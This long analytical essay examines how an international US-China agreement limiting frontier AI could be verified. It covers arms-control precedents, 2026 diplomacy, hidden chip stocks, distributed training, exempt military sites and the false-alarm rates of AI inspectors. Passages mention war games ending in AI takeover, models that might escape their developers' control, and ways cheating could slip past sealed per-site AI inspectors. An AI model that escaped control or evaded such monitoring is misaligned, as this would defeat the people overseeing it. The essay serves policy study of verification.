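According to Friedman, *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, depending on the author, and gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5 to 20 percent, which may be higher because it covers Plan A "or something like it". If the 48 percent applies across both ranges, the chance that states adopt such a deal and it survives ten years without serious impairment is roughly 2 to 10 percent.

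If the risk of collapse were the same every year, 48 percent over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year, or 23 percent over a four-year presidential term. These odds are the judgments of people who want the plan to succeed and who have little direct evidence, since no comparable agreement exists.

Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100 war games, around ten of which began with the American and Chinese governments already interested in a deal like Plan A. In one of these ten, the players restricted compute without opening up the research and made little progress on safety. A new administration then abandoned the restraint and raced to superintelligence, which ended in an AI takeover. He recalls something like this happening about twice. Players in a game may behave differently from governments, but the example shows how an agreement can end without any violation for an AI inspector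 to report.

Kokotajlo ranks a breakdown of the deal as the second most likely way for Plan A to fail, after regulators mistakenly approving a dangerous system. A breakdown could also leave the world in greater danger than before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that in the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back software progress. With a hundred times as many chips, the 58-day training run from the earlier example would take about 14 hours.

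To discourage states from leaving the agreement, Plan A would let each country disable the other's new data centers. The chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a wider war. Friedman warns that such vulnerability could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own. Kokotajlo would choose other countries if those two refused. The codes would also give each government the kind of remote control over its rival's chips that China accused Nvidia of building into the H20. The measure could therefore make states less willing to join.

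Kokotajlo responds to the low odds of adoption by arguing that politics can change quickly. He notes that the Trump administration first opposed AI regulation, then ordered a halt to Claude's deployment over fears that users could get around its safeguards. In several war games, the United States and China agreed to drastic shutdowns, but usually only after an AI system had gone rogue. A real shock might also persuade them to agree, though perhaps too late.

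### Refusals and withdrawals in arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites. In July 2001, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told them that the United States would not support it, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to uncover cheating and would risk exposing biodefense and commercial secrets. The negotiations ended without a protocol.

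Weeks later, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefense projects, including one that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, while some arms-control experts thought it might violate the convention. A foreign government could therefore have seen the refusal as a way to protect lawful secrets or to hide a violation. A discreet inspector would have addressed Mahley's concern about secrets, but not his doubt that inspections could find a hidden weapons program.

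North Korea shows how refusing inspection can be a warning. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, in 1985. Inspectors later found evidence that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and the next month it again announced its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

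In this case, inspection made the refusal informative because the inspectors already had physical evidence and asked to visit specific sites, but it did not keep North Korea in the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, although North Korea claimed in 2003 that it had already served all but one day in 1993. Three months would be very short for an AI agreement. After leaving, a state could use the 50,000-chip site to exceed the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, and a state with a million such chips could do so in less than three days.

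New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working on equal terms. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the limits on deployed weapons, and American officials later judged that it had not significantly exceeded them.

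By then the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections, so the procedures worked. The inspections stopped because relations had collapsed over a war. An AI inspector already in place would not have needed travel visas, but even a less intrusive inspector would probably not have kept them going. The limits outlasted the inspections partly because satellites can observe missile silos and submarine bases. Satellites could not similarly check which programs are running in a data center.

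Favorable inspection reports on one state may not keep another state in an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, partly because important restrictions would expire and the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and reduced inspectors' access from 2021.

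In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites. But in November 2025, the agency reported that it could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had last estimated at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Iran then declared void an understanding on renewed inspections reached two months earlier. A settlement still seemed distant in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed what Mint called "the ongoing war in Iran".

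These four cases are conspicuous failures, so they are weak evidence of how often agreements fail. Through 2025, North Korea was the only one of about 190 parties to the NPT to have announced its withdrawal. Still, of the main reasons for these breakdowns, better protection of secrets might have weakened only the American concern of 2001. Better inspection would not have removed North Korea's wish for a bomb, ended the war in Ukraine or satisfied Trump's objections to the terms of the Iran deal.

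### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed pacing frontier development and urged the United States to seek international limits with China, which he described as an authoritarian country that could abuse AI. According to The Insider, relaying a report by The Washington Post, the Chinese foreign ministry responded by accusing American AI executives of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation and unfair competition, and the state newspaper Global Times called the initiative part of a Cold War playbook to hold China back. Trump rejected a slowdown the same day the foreign ministry responded.

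China's minister of state security wrote in a magazine overseen by the country's internet regulator that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology. He pointed to American export controls on chips. This is the containment argument that Friedman expected China to make. It also suggests that China would be suspicious of an American offer of inspection while Washington is trying to restrict its access to compute.

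Before Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint. Xi was more cautious, saying that AI should always remain under human control. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November.

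The plans for November were modest. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they were still establishing the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

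Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how it would work. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a broader appeal by Xi to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

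Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. But according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

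Officials announced no cap, pause or inspections after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both governments were willing to discuss safety, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on frontier development. If either refused an AI inspector under these conditions, the refusal would be weak evidence that it intended to cheat.

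Public statements before negotiations can be bargaining positions. In September, Trump wanted to leave things as they were, but in November he talked of reasonable regulations, which went a little further. Congress may also apply pressure. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI development. None of this shows that either government is close to a binding limit, but their positions may change.

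### What would make refusal less likely

Governments could begin with a smaller agreement. Friedman favors narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and suggests access to declared civilian clusters and shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities. The leading state would have to give up less, and the state behind it would have to reveal less. Refusals would also be easier to interpret, because a government that refused to announce large civilian training runs could hardly claim that it was protecting military secrets. However, a narrow agreement may leave the most dangerous work unrestricted.

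The United States could also regulate its own companies first. Kokotajlo now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown this, because China would take an American proposal more seriously if Washington had already made sacrifices at home. Beijing would also find it harder to describe a limit as containment if American laboratories were already under it. Regulating first could let China catch up somewhat, but Kokotajlo thinks the effect would be small because much of China's progress copies American work.

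Honest states also need a way to prove they are complying. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unable to account for all the chips in China. It might then want a deal, open every site it knew about and still fail to convince the US government. He favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them. A chip register in each country would also help, and either government could start one without the other's permission.

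An AI inspector could help a government that would accept the limit but not publish its research. Kokotajlo describes each country's auditors bringing their own AI systems to the other's data centers. He presents this as an alternative to the full research transparency he prefers, and says the technology does not really exist yet. Until it is ready, inspectors could confirm by hand that chips were switched off, but a government would be much more likely to refuse a shutdown because its companies could not serve customers.

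Rewards for accepting inspection could persuade some states whose concern for secrecy is not enough on its own to make them refuse. Friedman mentions relief from export controls as a possible reward. If the United States sold advanced chips only to inspected data centers, a buyer that refused inspection would immediately lose that supply. But Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under license, as it tried to build its own industry. Access to American chips may therefore be a weaker incentive than it seems, and it will weaken further if Chinese chips improve.

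The agreement should also make leaving slower and less advantageous. After North Korea withdrew from the NPT, a 2009 UN Security Council resolution encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back material and equipment from any country that left the treaty. An AI agreement could similarly require a departing state to return or disable the chips it had received under the deal. Inspections would continue throughout the notice period, and an AI inspector could check that no large training runs had already begun. The state could still expel the inspector, but if it had received its best chips under the deal, it would have to develop frontier AI without them.

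## Secret government and military projects outside declared sites

A state can break a limit on AI without refusing inspection or leaving the agreement. It can admit the AI inspector to every site it has declared and do the forbidden work elsewhere. The inspector would correctly report that the declared sites had complied, but the report would provide no evidence about the rest of the country.

In the 1980s, Iraq hid a large uranium enrichment program from nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found none missing. Inspectors discovered the program after the 1991 Gulf War, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting all along. More skilled inspectors would have made little difference, because nobody had shown them those buildings.

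### Counting chips or searching for buildings

The parties can look for a covert project by accounting for every AI chip from the factory onward and investigating any that are missing. They can also search for undeclared data centers using satellites, power records and spies. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they expect counting chips to be more reliable.

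The main worry is that a hidden site can be small. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most of the electricity in them went to ordinary computing. A data center with such a cluster inside might look no different from above. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after three years the same computing would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

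A search for buildings would also lead inspectors to many irrelevant sites. If every state had to open its medium-sized data centers, these would include some that run classified government networks and contain no AI chips. AI chips are closer to what the agreement limits, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for making them.

Inspectors can start accounting for AI chips by visiting data centers, counting the chips on a known date and installing cameras that would show anyone removing them. New chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometers from the server. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that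 key could have a different device answer in the chip's place. Physical counts could begin at once, while location reports probably have to wait for chips that resist tampering better.

The parties would then keep a running balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips at declared sites

A small percentage error in this balance can hide a large project. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, a 1 percent error would be 2 million of them, 40 times as many as in the data center from the earlier example.

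Present estimates are much less accurate than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But ChinaTalk had to rely on public information, and an agreement could require manufacturers and buyers to disclose their records.

Smuggled chips will be missing from those books or falsely recorded in them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s (CNAS, 2025). In another case, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. At the first order's price of $50,000 a chip, half a million chips would cost $25 billion. A large state could afford that, but it would have to complete more than 200 orders of 2,400 chips without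 anyone noticing the pattern.

Some critics of Plan A object that accounting for every chip would create a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This seems exaggerated as long as the register covers only specialized chips in data centers, which few private citizens own. The objection would become more serious if better algorithms made dangerous training possible on gaming computers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe on privacy.

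### What AI adds to the search

Much of the work of finding undeclared sites is comparing records kept for different purposes. For example, a manufacturer's accounts might show that it sold 8,000 chips to a customer whose only declared site draws enough power for 5,000. The other 3,000 may be in storage, in another building or in another country. Analysts already make such comparisons, but they cannot check every customer every week. AI systems could compare sales, shipping documents, electricity bills and satellite images for thousands of customers, in many languages, and detect that two buyers share a director or that a warehouse has new cooling equipment.

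AI analysis produces a list of places to investigate. Some leads will be false alarms, and others will point to sites that inspectors can't enter. AI can make a suspicion more precise, but to confirm it, somebody still has to get inside the building or find a person who has been there.

AI-enabled verification also cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. If a chip left the factory before counting began and its buyer kept no honest records, there may be nothing to compare, so the date when counting starts matters a great deal. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Plan A assumes 200 million at the start of 2029. A state that wanted 500,000 hidden chips in 2029 would have to hide 2.5 percent of the world's current stock if perfect counting began now, but only 0.25 percent of the 2029 stock if counting began then.

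Chips also wear out. One reader of *AI 2040* believes that most stop working after about five years of use, which would shrink a hidden stock that nobody could replenish. The five-year figure is only that reader's impression, and a careful operator might make the chips last longer.

Counting chips works only if there are no secret chip factories. Building one is extremely difficult today because very few companies can supply the equipment. Scher and Thiergart warn that a superintelligent system might find new ways to make advanced chips without the suppliers that inspectors watch.

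### Plan A's covert-project estimates

The AI Futures Project tried to work out how much compute a determined state could hide and what it could do with it. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China signs the deal and starts a covert project. In a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project put the hidden compute at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are doing AI research and development, so the declared effort has about 200 times as much compute as the covert one.

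The covert project can win only if it stays undetected and progresses fast enough. According to a passage from the scenario that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the chance of both is less than 10 percent, so hiding would not be worthwhile. For example, a 30 percent chance of staying hidden and a 30 percent chance of being fast enough would give a 9 percent chance of both.

The number of chips China could hide is very uncertain. A reader commenting on the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million.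 The reader gives the median as 1.5 million, three times the scenario's figure, and a member of the project replies that this is before accounting for detection.

Astral Codex Ten reports a larger share, 1.5 percent (3 million of 200 million chips), and says the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. The follow-up post says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

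All these figures rest on favorable assumptions. The first is that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The second is that the deal begins about a year before AI systems can take over programming. A member of the project says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began later. The third is that declared laboratories improve their models mainly by adding chips, while regulators hold back progress in algorithms. A covert project could copy better algorithms but not the added chips. The fourth is that by 2040, lie detectors and better verification have made both governments very confident that nothing is hidden.

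Readers challenged several of these points. One asked why the covert effort would need more than ten years for what looks like one year's work, since in the scenario an unrestricted race reaches superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes effect. The project's answer is that the covert effort would have too little compute. With 1/200 of the chips, it would need 200 years to do as many operations as the declared laboratories do in one. Even if it needed only a twentieth of those operations, it would take ten years.

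Better algorithms would shorten this. Suppose the covert project can use every published improvement, and that algorithms need *a* times fewer operations each year for the same result. The time until it could train whatever the declared laboratories had the compute to train when the deal began is

years to catch up = log 200 / log *a*

If *a* is 3, roughly the recent rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the answer is 4.8 years. It rises to 7.6 years if *a* is 2 and 13 years if *a* is 1.5. This calculation is much simpler than the project's own model, but it suggests that a delay of more than a decade would require slowing algorithmic progress a great deal. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, and the same reader pointed out that a covert project could read it too. The Plan A project replies that this is why it wants progress to come from chips. It is doubtful that regulators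 could slow algorithmic progress that much, since they would have to judge which of thousands of research ideas to allow.

Another reader thinks a hidden project could be more dangerous under Plan A than in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, because a secretly developed AI might help its owner seize declared data centers and move its work there. Seizing 2 percent of 200 million chips would yield 4 million, eight times the hidden stock. A third reader expects states to cheat in small, deniable ways rather than through one large secret project. The estimate of less than 10 percent covers a bid for outright victory, so it is of little use for judging how likely such cheating is.

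### Whether hiding pays if the project fails

According to the objection on the project's blog, a covert project could benefit China even if it failed, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would get the same benefit by complying, so this is a weak argument that cheating would serve it better.

Suppose the slowdown is worth 20 to China and it loses 15 by restraining itself, so it gains 5 if it signs and complies. A covert project with a 10 percent chance of winning something worth 100 would add 10, but suppose it also has a 50 percent chance of being discovered. If China would lose 30 upon discovery, through the collapse of the deal and whatever followed, that risk subtracts 15 and leaves China with 0, so complying is better. If China would lose only 10, the risk subtracts 5 and leaves it with 10, twice what it gets by complying.

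The slowdown is worth 20 to China in every case, so it doesn't affect the choice between honest and dishonest membership. That choice depends on how much China would lose if the United States found out. The objection is stronger if China would never have signed without the option to cheat. If China lost 25 instead of 15 from its own restraint, honest membership would leave it worse off by 5, and with the smaller penalty the covert project would leave it exactly as well off as staying out. If the project had a slightly better chance of success, China's best choice would be to sign and cheat, and inspectors at declared sites would see no violation.

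The same reasoning applies to the United States, which has more chips to hide and a larger lead to protect.

### Why a quarter of a percent can be enough

The scenario treats 500,000 chips as too few to win a race, but they could break a compute cap in less than a week. Each H100-equivalent does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at the efficiency in the earlier example, so together they do 2 × 10²⁰. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could repeat it in

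5 × 10²⁶ / (500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

They would pass a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. Under the other estimates of what China could hide, they would still pass the cap, but the time needed would differ.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Where the figure comes from | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | Low end of the supplement's range | 72 days | 14 days |
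| 500,000 | 0.25% | Covert branch of the scenario | 29 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | Supplement's median, before detection | 10 days | 2 days |
| 3 million | 1.5% | Astral Codex Ten's account | 5 days | 1 day |

Whether this is a disaster depends on what the limit is for. If the parties cap training because any model above 10²⁶ FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control, one hidden run defeats the purpose, even if the other 99.75 percent of the world's chips are used within the rules. Even very thorough verification might not be enough. Plan A, as quoted by a reader, aims for 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of the compute. That would leave 0.1 percent unverified, which is the share shown in the first row of the table.

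If the parties mainly fear falling behind each other, the same project matters much less. The declared laboratories, with 100 million chips, could do the 29-day run in about three and a half hours. As long as they keep advancing, the covert project's model will already be behind theirs when it is finished. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects.

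A pause removes this protection, because a covert effort only has to catch up with laboratories that have stopped advancing. A member of the project makes this point against a proposal to dismantle the chip industry, arguing that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might do so in a long shutdown, when even slow secret progress could eventually lead to automated research. The reader who made the proposal replies that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of finding such an effort, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would then bomb it. The percentage is a guess, but it is at least plausible that a hidden effort would be more conspicuous in a world with few other advanced computers.

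A fixed cap also becomes easier to break as the world makes more chips. Today, 0.25 percent of the world's stock is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the stock grew to 200 million H100-equivalents, the same share would take about six days.

Algorithmic progress would also force the parties to keep lowering both the cap and the number of missing chips they tolerate. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years about 18,500 chips could do in 29 days what 500,000 could do at the start.

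### Training spread over many sites

Half a million H100s in one place would draw about 600 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Developers can instead use distributed training, which divides the work among data centers that may be far apart. Typically each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies consistent. These exchanges are the bottleneck, but researchers have reduced the traffic by letting each site train longer between them.

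Developers already train models across multiple data centers openly. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way, but over its own very fast network. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected training across many smaller sites to become feasible, although they had not reviewed the research thoroughly. Their example is 100,000 H100s split into 20 clusters of 5,000. Even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive, a state intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford it.

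Splitting Plan A's hidden stock the same way would mean 100 sites of 6 megawatts each. If the penalty took the form of extra time, the 29-day run would take 38 days. Distribution would therefore slow the project only a little and remove its most visible feature.

Spreading a secret project across more sites would also give rivals more chances to discover it. Suppose rivals have a 2 percent chance each year of discovering any one site, independently of the others. Their chance of discovering at least one site within a year would be 33 percent with 20 sites and 87 percent with 100. Real discoveries are not independent, because the sites would share suppliers, staff and network links. This could help rivals, since one discovery may lead them to the rest, but a government that concealed one site well would probably conceal the others in the same way.

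Distributed training also weakens inspection at declared sites. If one customer used 5,000 chips at each of 20 inspected data centers for 29 days, the combined work would reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations, but each site would do only 5 percent of it. If each site has its own AI inspector that may judge only that site, all 20 inspectors can correctly answer "complied". To catch the violation, they would have to compare findings, which conflicts with the plan to seal each one in a room and let out only a short answer. The parties could let inspectors pass coded fingerprints of jobs to a second sealed system that looks for matches. This would take more engineering, and the second system would hold information about every laboratory.

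Limiting the connections between groups of chips might be simpler. Scher and Thiergart favor a design in which, for example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This could keep declared chips out of a secret training run, but it would not address chips that inspectors have never seen.

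### Exempted military facilities

An exempted military site may be legal and known to the other side, but it creates the same problem as a hidden one, because outsiders cannot check what its chips compute. Governments will want these exemptions, and the line between military and civilian sites will be hard to draw. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, examined 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers. At least 88 of them, about 10 percent, had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. The report also describes new large data centers that serve military applications.

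The count covers organizations, not chips, and a tie to a sanctioned body does not prove that a data center does military work. The count still suggests that an exemption for everything connected with the armed forces could cover a substantial part of the industry. American companies also sell AI to the US military, so the United States could claim an equally broad exemption.

The earlier advice to keep military work at separate sites protects secrets, but it also gives a government a lawful place for a forbidden project. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. Militaries can also power such sites without using a civilian grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

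A quota on chips would be a reasonable compromise. The parties would count the chips that went into an exempt site without checking what it computes. One H100-equivalent does about 1.3 × 10²² useful operations in a year, so roughly 8,000 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that wanted a year's warning of a breach could accept an exemption of that size. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the equivalent quota a year later would be about 2,600 chips.

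Military commanders would probably find these quotas far too low, since they need chips to run models as well as to train them. The slow external links described above could allow larger quotas, because a site could then run many models at once without being able to combine all its chips for training. Outside inspectors would still have to check the cabling inside military bases from time to time. If the armed forces refused, the rival would have to assume that any exempted chip might be part of a secret training run.

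An AI inspector could compare deliveries to exempt sites with the register and check that civilian laboratories were not sending those sites unfinished models to train further. It could not confirm that the sites obeyed the cap.

### Projects in other countries

A state can also do forbidden work on chips in another country. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by a commission that advises the US Congress, warned that cloud computing increases the danger of advanced compute "leaking" into China. The chips stay abroad while the customer sends code and data and receives the results. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes compute that Chinese users access through the cloud, which it lists as one of the two largest sources.

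Export rules address part of this problem. The US Commerce Department has confirmed that subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need a license to buy advanced chips wherever they operate, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*. The rule had existed since November 2023, but companies had been asking whether it was still enforced. A license requirement for buying chips does not determine who may rent them.

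The most important factor is whether the host country belongs to the agreement. If Malaysia, for example, is a party, inspectors can enter its data centers and an AI inspector can read the customers' jobs. Inspectors would still need to find out which government is behind a customer, and AI is good at comparing ownership records across countries. If the host is not a party, its data centers are undeclared sites, possibly operating with the host's full approval. The parties could then withhold chips from the host, as long as they controlled the supply.

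This gives the United States and China a reason to bring other countries in early. Under Plan A, countries that agree to follow the rules get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produce. A third country could otherwise host a project for one of the two rivals, and would only need to provide electricity and buildings and keep the project secret. Astral Codex Ten's account underrates this danger when it calls including other countries a nice gesture and not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI by itself.

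### People who know

A covert project may leave no trace in chip records or satellite images, but it still needs people to run it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because they work for almost any kind of violation. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 percent. Once AI does most of the research, 100 people might be enough, and the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

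The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that even 0.1 percent may be too optimistic for a secretive state. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly expanded a program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it but got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Fear and patriotism kept people quiet, as did the practice of telling each employee only a small part of the whole.

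*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected channels for a government-led project to build highly capable AI, including emergency procedures, formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These would help a leader who wanted to know about danger inside the project. But if the leader had ordered a violation of the agreement, complaints that went only to the leader would achieve nothing. Employees would need a safe way to report it to the other parties, which most governments would consider espionage.

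An agreement could require each state to legalize reporting secret projects and let inspectors interview staff without a government official in the room. The parties could also offer asylum and money to people who brought evidence. Rival states might hesitate, since the reporting channel would also attract spies and people with a grudge.

A halt in publication can also be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. AI could monitor thousands of AI researchers for similar gaps and for sudden changes of employer or address. Scher and Thiergart think tracking key personnel could be promising where other methods fail, but warn that it raises concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

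## False alarms, ambiguous findings and who settles disputes

A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a covert project or retired. Most clues that an AI inspector or an intelligence agency could find also have innocent explanations, so a verification system will sometimes flag a state that has complied. Governments that have seen many false alarms may hesitate to act on a real violation.

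### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites, and an AI inspector checks each one every month. At sites that are complying, it wrongly reports a violation in 0.1 percent of checks. With 12,000 checks a year, even this low error rate produces 12 false alarms. Suppose also that a real violation occurs once every five years and the inspector has a 90 percent chance of catching it. It then raises 0.18 true alarms a year on average, so

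chance that an alarm is true = 0.18 / (0.18 + 12) ≈ 1.5 percent

The inspector correctly clears 99.9 percent of honest sites, but more than 98 percent of its alarms are false because nearly every site it checks is honest. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the sites checked. If violations were ten times as common, about 87 percent of alarms would be false. Two governments could therefore accept the same error rates and still interpret an alarm very differently if one trusts its rival and the other expects its rival to cheat.

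A second check can help a great deal. Suppose human inspectors examine every alarm, or repeat part of the calculation, and clear 99 percent of the false alarms while confirming 90 percent of the true ones. About 57 percent of the remaining alarms would be true, and they would come only once every three and a half years, rarely enough for heads of government to consider each one personally. But the two checks together would catch 81 percent of violations, instead of the 90 percent caught by the first alone.

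| Checks | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inspector alone | 12 | 0.18 | 1.5% |
| With an independent second check | 0.12 | 0.16 | 57% |
| With a second check that shares the first one's errors | 6 | 0.16 | 2.6% |

The last row shows the result if the second check clears only half the false alarms. This could happen if the second check were another AI model trained on much the same data, because both models might wrongly flag the same unusual but legal program. Repeating the calculation or visiting the site would probably clear more false alarms, since these checks rely on different evidence.

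### How the alarm threshold affects cheating

The parties also have to decide how strong evidence must be to trigger an alarm. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) describes an unavoidable trade-off in which a lower threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. In its example from physics, someone who waits for decisive evidence detects a real effect less than 40 percent of the time. It adds that in a military setting a false alarm might mean shooting down one's own pilot, so choosing a threshold depends on values as well as statistics.

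In arms control, some of the evidence also comes from a party that may want to mislead. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace them to work on disarmament in the 1960s. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. Let α be the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a violation. As before, G is what a state gains by cheating successfully and L is what it loses if caught. Let F be what a false alarm costs an honest state. The state does better by complying if

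−F × α > −L × (1 − β) + G × β

The left side is what an honest state can expect, and the right side is what a cheat can expect. The table shows how the threshold affects the choice between complying and cheating. It assumes that the strength of the evidence is normally distributed, that other parties punish every violation they detect, and that false alarms do honest states very little harm.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a year at 1,000 sites | Violations caught | Largest gain still deterred, as a multiple of the loss if caught |
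|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 74% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 90% | 9 |
| 1% | 120 | 98% | 48 |

Governments embarrassed by 12 false alarms a year might insist on the threshold in the first row. The old threshold deterred a state that could gain five times what it risked losing, but under the new one that state would do better by cheating. Avenhaus shows that if an inspector announces a false-alarm rate below a certain level, the inspected state's best choice is to cheat.

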